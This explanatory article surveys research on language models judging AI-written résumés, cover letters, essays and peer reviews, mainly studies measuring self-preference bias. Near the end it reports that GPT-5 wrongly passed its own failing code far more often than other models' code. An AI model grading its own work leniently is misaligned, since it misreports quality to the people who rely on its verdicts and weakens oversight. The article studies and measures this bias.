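# AI evaluators judging AI-written submissions in hiring, grading and peer review

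## How language models came to write and judge the same texts

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then writes in response to a request, or prompt. OpenAI made one available to the general public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. People soon used it for writing on which others judge them, such as résumés, cover letters, student essays and research papers. Employers, universities and scientific conferences already had more of this writing than they could comfortably read, and language models can also evaluate it. A model may now rank a job application that a model drafted, and sometimes the same model does both.

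Any text that someone sends in for judgement is a submission. A language model that scores, ranks or chooses between submissions is an evaluator.

AI developers began using models as judges because they wanted to compare thousands of chatbot answers and found human raters slow and expensive. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, trace the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who found that strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also warned that such a judge might favour its own answers. Developers still rely on the method, including for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

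Elsewhere, AI evaluators were attractive mainly because they could handle large numbers of submissions. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the conference recruited a committee of over 28,000 people to review them. Their AI evaluator reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

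### From submission to decision

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer can interview ten. Each applicant uploads a résumé and perhaps a cover letter, which a language model may have polished or written. The employer's software extracts job titles, dates and skills from the file. Then a recruiter, a keyword filter or an AI evaluator ranks the applicants, and those at the top form the shortlist. The employer interviews them and then makes an offer.

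An evaluator can match each résumé to the job description, score it, or rank the whole pool, with or without a recruiter checking the result. Xu and colleagues point out that mistakes at this stage have unequal consequences. Passing a weak candidate wastes some interview time, but when the evaluator rejects a strong one, the firm loses that candidate for good and never learns of the mistake.

Essay grading involves fewer steps. The teacher sets a question, often with a rubric, which lists the criteria and the marks available for each. The student writes the essay, perhaps with a model's help on ideas, structure or prose. A grader then marks it and adds comments, and in large examinations a second grader may mark it too. An AI evaluator can be the only grader or the second one, or it can draft a mark and feedback for the teacher to approve. Students, unlike job applicants, are usually not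 competing for a fixed number of places, so a generous evaluator inflates everyone's marks without necessarily denying anyone a place.

More people handle a research paper than a job application or a student's assignment. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning venue, is a convenient example because it publishes its reviews. The organisers can reject a paper at once for breaking the rules, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, several reviewers each write an assessment and give a numerical rating, and the authors reply. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and replies, then writes a metareview that summarises the case and recommends acceptance or rejection. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or roughly four reviews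 per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of the valid submissions.

Models could be used at almost any stage of peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists matching reviewers to papers, discussion with authors, the metareview and the acceptance decision. Conferences allow fewer uses, and their rules vary. AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation, to each paper that reached full review, and kept all its human reviewers. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies in 2026, one that banned models from reviewing and one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their prose (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires a reviewer who uses a model to disclose it and hand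 over an original assessment written without it.

These rules matter because, even if a conference doesn't use an AI evaluator itself, a reviewer can paste a paper into a chatbot, ask for a verdict and submit the answer under their own name.

### Asking a model for a verdict

An evaluator receives a prompt containing the submission and instructions, and its verdict is the text it writes back. The prompt specifies one of three formats for the verdict.

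In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two submissions and names the better one. Researchers like this format because it measures a preference directly. If two versions of a résumé have the same substance, an unbiased evaluator should pick each about half the time, and any consistent departure from half needs an explanation. Models also tend to favour either the first or the second text they see, so careful experimenters run every pair in both orders. The drawback for an employer is the number of comparisons, since 200 applicants form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs.

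A single score needs only one prompt per applicant, but the scores may bunch together. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with those of the human reviewers. The humans gave accepted papers 5.18 on average and rejected papers 3.65. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave accepted papers 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03. A shortlist based on scores like that would be close to random. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better, reproducing a little over half of the human gap.

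With a rubric, the evaluator rates several criteria separately. Fichtl and colleagues used one to assess reviews of papers. GPT-5 read the paper and one review of it, rated the review from one to five on understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and then gave an overall mark on a seven-point scale. Teachers grade in much the same way, and a rubric at least leaves a record that someone can check. But the evaluator still decides what deserves a four for evidence, and polished wording could raise the ratings on every criterion at once.

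None of the three formats shows whether the verdict is right. Checking that requires a ground truth, an independent standard of which submission is better. Arithmetic problems have one, but job applications mostly do not, because an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. An essay's mark is itself a human judgement, so researchers usually settle for measuring how well an evaluator agrees with human graders, who do not always agree with each other.

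Reviewers also disagree about papers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had separate groups of reviewers judge the same papers, and Baumann and colleagues cite the result as evidence that outcomes depend a good deal on who reviews. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because two sound reviews of one paper can focus on different things. So when an evaluator picks the AI-written text over the human one, nobody can look up whether it was the better text. Experimenters have to compare texts with the same substance or ask people to judge them too.

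### Who wrote the submission

The writer of a submission can be related to the evaluator in four ways. The examples below use models from the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator.

| Writer of the résumé | Example | Who gains if the evaluator favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator itself | GPT-4o | Applicants who happen to use the employer's model |
| A related model | GPT-4o-mini, also from OpenAI | Users of the same developer's products |
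| An unrelated model | DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer | Applicants who use other AI tools |
| A person | The applicant, unaided | Applicants who do without AI |

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour its own text more than the quality of that text justifies. A preference for AI writing is broader and covers text by any language model. If GPT-4o picks a résumé it wrote over one written by a human, it may be favouring its own style or the smooth, orderly prose that most models produce. Only a comparison that includes an unrelated model's text can separate the two explanations, so Xu and colleagues tested each model's résumés against both human originals and rival models' versions. A preference for a related model's text is harder to classify, because models from one developer often share training data and methods and may therefore share habits of phrasing.

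A model can also judge its own writing in research. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 graded the reviews, including some it had written.

Texts often have two writers, a person and a model, though the discussion so far has assumed one. A text is AI-generated if a model did all the work and AI-assisted if a person did part of it. The line between the two is blurry, so when NeurIPS (2026) required "substantially human-written" submissions in its track for position papers (papers that argue for a viewpoint), it had to sort the possible uses of AI by how acceptable they were. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly acceptable, while heavy line editing, reorganisation and translation were borderline. Asking a model to write a passage from a one-sentence plan was unacceptable, even if a person tidied the result.

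Light AI assistance can also change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, under various instructions. The meaning shifted even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. An evaluator that reads an AI-assisted essay may therefore be judging an argument the student never made, and an experimenter who has a model "polish" a résumé cannot assume that the substance is unchanged.

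### How common it is

Estimates of AI use in hiring depend heavily on who runs the survey. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share that lets a model judge applicants is presumably smaller. An earlier survey by NACE, the National Association of Colleges and Employers, found that fewer than 22% of employers used AI in recruiting in 2025. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building software and so has a commercial interest in the result, reported a far higher figure. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% of the 1,000 American hiring managers in its 2026 poll said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking applications.

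NACE's *Ready or Reluctant* (2026) reports that 46% of graduating American students used AI in their job search, up from 33% the year before. About two-thirds of the earlier year's users, or roughly a fifth of all graduating students, had help with a cover letter. Other samples show higher rates. NACE's *AI in the Job Search* cites research in which more than 60% of students had used generative AI to write or edit their résumés and cover letters. In CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), 64% of 3,207 candidates had used AI for an application, but CharityJob is a British job board surveying its own market.

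Students use models more than anyone else, though mostly not to write for them. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 on behalf of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Kortext, which sells study software, sponsored the survey. About 94% of the students had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, most often to have a concept explained. A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had put such text straight into an assignment, up from 3% two years earlier. It is much less clear how many graders pass essays to a model.

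The figure that researchers cite most for peer review comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. Pangram ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and sorted them into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the detector classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, he ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none of them as fully AI-generated. The conference's organisers also ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged, but they gave no total.

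The papers themselves contained less AI text. Emi found that 9% of the submissions were more than half AI text. The share may be rising fast, at least in some venues. NeurIPS also used Pangram's detector on its position-paper track, and the detector flagged AI text in every section of 8.2% of papers in 2025 and 28.2% in 2026.

Even on the lower estimates, many AI-written submissions must already be reaching AI evaluators. Whether this distorts outcomes depends on whether evaluators favour AI text more than its quality deserves. If rewording alone can raise a score, applicants and authors have a reason to reword even when they have nothing to add. Employers, teachers and conferences will also adapt. They can change the evaluator, ban the tools or give written submissions little weight, and each change affects what kind of writing benefits applicants, students and authors.

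## How screening models choose between human résumés and their own

Xu and colleagues tested nine models for self-preference in hiring by giving each one two versions of the same person's résumé, one written by the applicant and one by the model, and asking which was stronger. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the six larger models favoured their own versions by 67% to 82%. That range depends on which differences between the résumés the researchers were able to control for.

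### Two versions of one applicant

The résumés came from a public dataset of 2,484 scraped from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. The applicants worked in 24 occupations, from chefs to engineers, and wrote before language models were common, so the prose was their own. After cleaning, 2,245 had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves.

The researchers changed only the summary of each résumé. The summary is free prose, but a model rewriting the work history or education might garble or invent facts. Each model received a résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary from the rest.

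Evaluators tend to reward length, so the models had to write summaries of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human summaries. GPT-4o-mini's summaries all fell between 49 and 79 words. The human summaries kept their original lengths, which ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, so in many pairs the human summary was much shorter or longer than the model's.

Xu and colleagues told the evaluator that it was a résumé screener and asked which candidate's résumé was stronger. It had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers randomised which version came first. They supplied no job description, so "stronger" could only mean stronger in general. They describe inserting each new summary into the full résumé, but their example comparisons contain only the summaries, so the evaluator apparently saw just two short paragraphs.

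If so, the AI-written version had an advantage because it drew on the whole résumé. In the one set of examples from the main experiment, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude, a talent for network problems and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's summary of the same person adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An evaluator could pick GPT-4o's summary because it contains more about the candidate. The applicant's summary also has a stray space in the middle of "analytical", which looks like a scraping error.

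### Turning choices into a percentage

The simpler of the two measures, which the researchers call statistical parity, is the difference between how often a model chooses its own summary and how often it chooses the applicant's. GPT-4o chose its own in 98.8% of pairs and the applicant's in 1.2%, a raw gap of 97.6 percentage points. An evaluator with no preference would have a gap of zero.

The other measure, equal opportunity, is the same difference for summaries of equal quality. The researchers estimated it mainly with a conditional logistic regression, a statistical method for explaining choices within pairs. It gives each summary a score. Writing by the evaluator itself adds an amount β (beta) to the score, and measured features of the text, such as length, add or subtract further amounts. The larger the difference between the two scores, the more likely the evaluator is to choose the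 higher one:

P(own summary chosen) = e^(β + d) / (1 + e^(β + d))

Here d is the net advantage of the evaluator's own summary on the measured features. Both summaries describe one applicant, so the applicant's actual career cancels out. If the texts also match on every measured feature, d is zero and the probability is e^β / (1 + e^β). Subtracting the probability that the evaluator picks the human text gives the bias:

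bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the odds in favour of its own text are about ten to one. It would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the applicant's about nine times. The 82% bias at the top of the published range is the difference between those two rates, not how often the model chose its own summary.

The table below shows both measures, in percentage points, for each model judging its own summaries against the applicants'. The last column comes from a separate test, described later, in which the models only polished the applicant's writing.

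| Evaluator | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment | Adjusted gap, polished summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

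The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The preference is strong in the big models and weak or absent in the small ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that bigger models are better at recognising their own writing, and they found that telling an evaluator to ignore authorship reduced the bias. But the models at the bottom of the table may show little bias because they cannot tell two summaries apart. Authorship and all the measured features together explain almost none of LLaMA-3.2-1B's choices, which look close to random. An employer would gain nothing by screening with a model that chooses at random, even though it would show no bias.

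The adjustment for quality uses two groups of features. The first comes from a word-counting program and covers things like sentence length, long words, pronouns, punctuation and emotional tone. The second consists of automatic scores for how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. These features describe style and overlap fairly well but do not directly measure whether a summary tells an employer anything useful, so some of what the regression assigns to authorship may be ordinary quality that nobody measured.

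GPT-4o's choices also varied very little. Its raw gap of 97.6 points means that it preferred the applicant's version in only about 27 of 2,245 pairs, and the estimate of how it would choose between résumés of equal quality depends heavily on those few. That may be one reason the estimates have changed between versions of the study. An earlier analysis, also of 2,245 pairs, gave GPT-4o a β of 2.709, a bias of 88%, and found biases of 68% to 88% for the larger models. In a conference abstract of October 2025, Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92%. Every version finds a large preference among the larger models, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

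### What the human judges add

As a second check on quality, the researchers hired 18 people through Prolific, a site that pays members of the public to take part in studies. Three people judged each type of comparison, and each person saw 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They rated both summaries in each pair for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then chose the better one.

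The judges compared 30 pairs of summaries for each of three evaluators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Whenever the judges rated the applicant's summary at least as good as the model's, the model still chose its own, a bias of 100%. This counts against the idea that the AI-written versions won purely on merit, but the result rests on only some of the 30 pairs per evaluator.

The human judges, who were not necessarily recruiters, could open the original résumé and were told to choose the summary that represented it more effectively. The AI evaluator was told to choose the stronger candidate. The judges could therefore prefer a modest, accurate summary that the evaluator rejected, even if the evaluator did not favour AI text. A better check would ask experienced recruiters to choose the stronger candidate too, and would use enough pairs to produce hundreds of disagreements.

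### When the rival text is also AI-written

The researchers also had three of the models compare their own summaries with each other's, to separate self-preference from a broader preference for AI writing. The table gives the same measures as before. A negative number means the evaluator preferred the other model's summary.

| Evaluator | Rival writer | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment | Adjusted gap, polished summaries |
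|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 27.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.3-70B | 68.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1 | −17.9 | −21.1 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | 45.0 | 4.9 | −25.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 1.6 | −3.4 | 33.4 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured itself. GPT-4o, the model with the largest bias against applicants, chose its own summary only about 30% of the time when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the other. In the main experiment, LLaMA-3.3-70B had no clear preference after adjustment. The human judges' estimate of LLaMA's bias against GPT-4o's text was also inconclusive, at about 13% with a margin of error from −22% to 47%.

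If the 82% mainly reflected GPT-4o favouring its own writing, GPT-4o should also have preferred its summaries to DeepSeek-V3's. It didn't, so most of its preference over applicants' summaries must come from something the AI-written ones share, which could be their style, extra facts or better prose. On this evidence, using a capable model made a large difference for job seekers, while using the same model as the employer mattered much less and sometimes backfired.

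### Polishing instead of rewriting

Many applicants write a draft and ask a model to tidy it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with edited summaries. They told each model to improve the wording of the applicant's own summary, keep every claim and the approximate length, and add no new skills or achievements. This removes most of the advantage the models had gained from reading the whole résumé.

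The preference weakened after adjustment but did not disappear. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 49%, so it chose its own version about 74 times in 100 instead of 91. Among the six larger models, bias ranged from 47% to 69%. Extra information may therefore explain part of the original result, but much of these models' bias remains without it. The adjusted figures are also the better guide to ordinary AI-assisted applications.

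Not all the models followed their instructions. In one printed example, an applicant claimed a "proven ability to establish rapport with clients", and one of the small LLaMA models expanded this into a claim of long-term relationships that support business objectives.

The same examples may help explain why some biases fell much further than others. The applicant had opened with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B kept those words, while GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B replaced them with phrases such as "results-driven". Bias fell by 14 to 33 points for the first three models, which edited lightly, and by only about 4 to 10 points for the other three, which edited more heavily. GPT-4o's polished summaries also lost every comparison with another model's, including the two in which GPT-4o was the evaluator. One example proves little, but the pattern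 is consistent with evaluators responding to how much AI phrasing a summary contains, whichever model supplied it.

### From pairs to shortlists

Xu and colleagues also simulated how employers draw up shortlists. For each of the 24 occupations, they drew five candidates at random and took two summaries for each, one written by the candidate and one by the evaluator. They shuffled the ten summaries and asked the evaluator to choose the best four for the role. They ran this 30 times per occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B. An evaluator with no preference would pick, on average, two human-written and two AI-written summaries.

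All three models chose their own résumés too often. The researchers report that candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were "23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted", with the largest advantages in sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as automotive work and agriculture.

The figure is a gap in percentage points, calculated by subtracting the human percentage from the AI percentage, so zero means equal treatment. Most readers would instead take it as a relative increase, the way a 60% pay rise means 1.6 times the salary. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means AI-written summaries take 80% of the four places and human-written ones take 20% (3.2 places against 0.8), so the AI-written summaries are four times as likely to get through. If the percentages are each summary's chance of selection, the split is 70% against 10%, and the AI-written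 summaries are seven times as likely to get through.

At the lower end, a gap of 23 percentage points makes the AI-written summary 1.6 or 1.8 times as likely to succeed, depending on which percentages the researchers used. Reading "60% more likely" as a relative increase therefore gives roughly the smallest effect in the simulation.

In the simulation, each candidate competed against a second version of themselves, and both could make the shortlist. Every AI-written summary came from the evaluator's own model, so the result cannot separate the benefit of using that model from the benefit of using any model. The prompt asked for the best fit for "the role" but included no job description, and the evaluator saw only summaries, with no work history.

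Nobody was hired from these shortlists, so the simulation cannot show whether the favoured candidates would have done the job worse. It measures how a model's preference between summaries affects which four of ten candidates it shortlists. The effect could be much smaller in real hiring, where the summary is only one part of a résumé.

### Newer models and fuller applications

The models in the experiment mostly date from 2024, and employers now have much newer ones. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) nearly replicated the experiment with newer models, although they studied cover letters. They took CVs from the same public dataset and paired them with real job descriptions for ten posts, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer. Eleven models each wrote a letter for 50 candidates per job, 5,500 letters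 in all. Nine of the same models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10, four times each.

The researchers compared the score each evaluator gave a writer's letter with that evaluator's average score for the same candidate and job. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.45 points on average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, lost 0.53. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12.

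Self-preference was small too. With the CV in view, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters 0.22 points more than its average, the most of any model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no extra points. But the nine evaluators as a group also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters an extra 0.10 points, and subtracting this leaves about 0.12 points of self-preference. The same subtraction leaves about 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By comparison, when CVs were scored alone, candidates who closely matched the job scored 2.25 points higher than those who matched it moderately.

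Small scoring differences can still decide who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV, then gave the top 25 candidates cover letters from one model and the bottom 25 candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because the two groups used different models. Roughly two more would have lost theirs anyway, because adding letters changed the ranking even when everyone used the same model.

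When evaluators had the CV, DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depended on the letter's writer more than any other evaluator's did. It most overrated letters by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. As in the résumé experiment, the writer an evaluator favours most can easily be a competitor's model.

The difference between a preference of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale and a model choosing itself 91 times in 100 is partly due to format. A score shows how large a preference is, but when an evaluator must answer "A" or "B", even a tiny preference could produce an overwhelming majority if it is consistent. The other reason is that Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters. They suggest that applicants who avoid AI altogether face a larger disadvantage than the ones they measured, but they base this on earlier work, including the résumé experiment. Their results are good evidence that self-preference among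 newer models is modest when a CV is available, but they don't show how those models would treat an applicant who didn't use AI.

Wording can still affect an evaluator's scores when it has a full résumé and clear criteria. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and had small open models score each full résumé against a list of job requirements. They then changed the presentation while checking that the required facts stayed the same. One version had AI-polished prose, another was wordier, a third turned bullet points into paragraphs, and a fourth imitated the way software can scramble a file's layout.

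The new presentation changed 29% to 46% of the verdicts on which of two candidates was better, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate, picking the candidate designed to be stronger 78% of the time, but it still changed its verdict in 30% of comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, AI polish changed 40% of verdicts and layout damage changed 47%.

These rates measure how often verdicts change, and they don't show that evaluators favour AI text. A changed verdict may correct an earlier mistake, and because the models scored each résumé separately, a tie that becomes a narrow win also counts as a change. The candidates were synthetic and the evaluators had at most eight billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the models that large employers use. Still, scrambling the layout changed Qwen's verdicts more than AI polish did, even though a scrambled layout has no trace of an AI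 writer's style. If rankings change after applicants start using AI, an employer therefore can't assume that self-preference is the cause.

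## How much of the preference is bias, and what causes it

The résumé experiment could not measure how much of the evaluators' preference for AI-written summaries was bias, because there was no ground truth for which version was better. Without any bias, the AI-written text may be better, or the evaluator may be unable to tell and make mistakes that look like favouritism. Researchers have tested these two explanations mainly on maths, factual questions and code, where they can independently check which of two answers is right.

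### When the evaluator's own answer is better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models answer 500 maths problems, a set of multiple-choice questions and a set of programming exercises. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. It saw both answers without names, judged each pair in both orders, and could call a tie. Two contradictory verdicts also counted as a tie.

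Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer over another model's and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time. For the larger models, the figure was 81% to 89% on factual questions and code. Chen and colleagues call it legitimate self-preference when a model chooses its own answer and that answer is correct. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

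Both figures can be true because the model's errors were rare. Suppose an evaluator and a rival disagree on 100 problems, and the evaluator is right on 90 and the rival on the other 10. The evaluator chooses its own answer on 88 of the 90 and on 8 of the 10. It is then right in 88 of the 96 cases where it chose its own answer, or 92%, but it rejected the rival's answer in 8 of the 10 cases where the rival was right.

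By the same arithmetic, an evaluator that chose itself all 100 times without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, so a high rate of legitimate self-preference may only mean that a strong model faced weaker ones. The study also found that models which solve more problems are more accurate evaluators. That may have the same explanation, because a model that always chose itself would become a more accurate evaluator just by getting better at maths.

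The 86% figure may not reflect favouritism either, though it looks more damaging. An evaluator that checks solutions by working through the problem may well repeat the mistake it made in its own solution, and then the rival's correct answer will look wrong. It would probably also accept someone else's solution if it contained the same mistake.

### When the evaluator cannot tell

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a control to measure self-preference. They take a question that the evaluator answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly, show the evaluator both answers in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own. Then they replace the evaluator's answer with one from another model that also got the question wrong, and ask again. The question and the correct answer stay the same, but neither answer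 is now the evaluator's own. The self-preference is the difference between the probabilities of choosing the wrong answer in the two tests.

Here is an invented example with four questions. Each percentage is the probability that the evaluator votes for the wrong answer.

| Question | Evaluator's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
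| 2 | 50% | 55% | −5 |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 4 | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| Average | 55% | 50% | +5 |

This evaluator chooses its own inferior answer 55% of the time, which is the rate a researcher would report without the control. It chooses an inferior answer it didn't write 50% of the time, so 50 of the 55 percentage points, or 91%, have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. An evaluator that chose at random would score 50% in both cases and show no self-preference.

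Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and ran the control on 37,448 comparisons. They attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the evaluator's uncertainty. With the control, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Evaluator | Task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the control, in points |
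|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The reductions vary widely by model and task. The average matches the simple mean of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of model and task, excluding news summaries. In about a third of those combinations, the reduction exceeds 100% because the evaluator preferred the other model's wrong answer to its own. These cases offset those where much of the self-preference remains. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its measured self-preference on maths, although that estimate is based on only 20 problems. Gemma-2-9B kept about half on open-ended requests. Larger models generally kept more.

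"Uncertainty" is also a broad label for what the control removes. The control subtracts anything the evaluator would do for another model's text as well as its own, including guessing, repeating a common mistake or liking the way models write. Roytburg and colleagues support their reading by showing that votes were about as uncertain when the evaluator judged its own text as when it judged another model's. Even so, an evaluator that favoured all AI writing equally over human writing would score zero under this control, although applicants who wrote their own résumés would still lose to those who used AI.

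The negative results for news summaries are hard to interpret. A summary has no checkable answer, so the researchers had GPT-5 decide which of two was better. GPT-4's summary and its substitute both had to lose to the same reference, but the substitute might have lost by less. The substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and if their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 would have been right to prefer them. This problem is unlikely to undermine the control as a whole, because evaluators and their substitutes had similar overall win rates across all the tasks, and stricter matching gave consistent results.

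Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used a different control that needs no wrong answers. Two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response out of ten, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores were within 0.25 of each other. They measured how often an evaluator chose its own response from these pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its text. They also dropped any evaluator that could not tell good responses from clearly bad ones. According to the summary in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), eight of 20 evaluators favoured their own responses and nine were biased against them. So an average near zero can hide quite strong biases in both directions.

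### Mistakes that an evaluator misses in its own work

Uncertainty does not fully explain the preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, check their own and each other's work against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For programming problems, each criterion was a test the program should pass, and running the program showed whether it did.

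For each evaluator, the researchers divided the share of its own failed criteria that it wrongly marked as passed by the same share for unrelated models. A ratio of one means equal treatment. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but under 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8. Qwen 3 235B judged its own work slightly more strictly than that of others.

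GPT-5 was the best programmer of the 12, so its remaining mistakes may simply have been subtle ones that any evaluator would miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 evaluators judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest. On 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to pass its own program wrongly. But the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about six to about one among the programs that were hardest to judge.

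So GPT-5 did miss mistakes in its own code that it caught in other models' code. The cause could still be the repeated error from the maths example. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it the same way when it checks the program, while another model's different mistake is easy to spot. GPT-oss-120B's results fit this explanation well. It was six times as likely to pass its own failed code as an unrelated model's, but nine times as likely to pass GPT-5's. If it favoured code because it had written it, it should have been most lenient with its own code, whereas two models from one developer could easily share misunderstandings. The practical harm is the same either way, since the evaluator's scores are wrong in its own favour.

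On other tasks the effect was much smaller. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as using no commas, only two of the 12 evaluators had a ratio clearly above one. On medical advice, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models would have, after allowing for how lenient it was overall. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own medical advice than on other models'.

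### Recognition and familiarity

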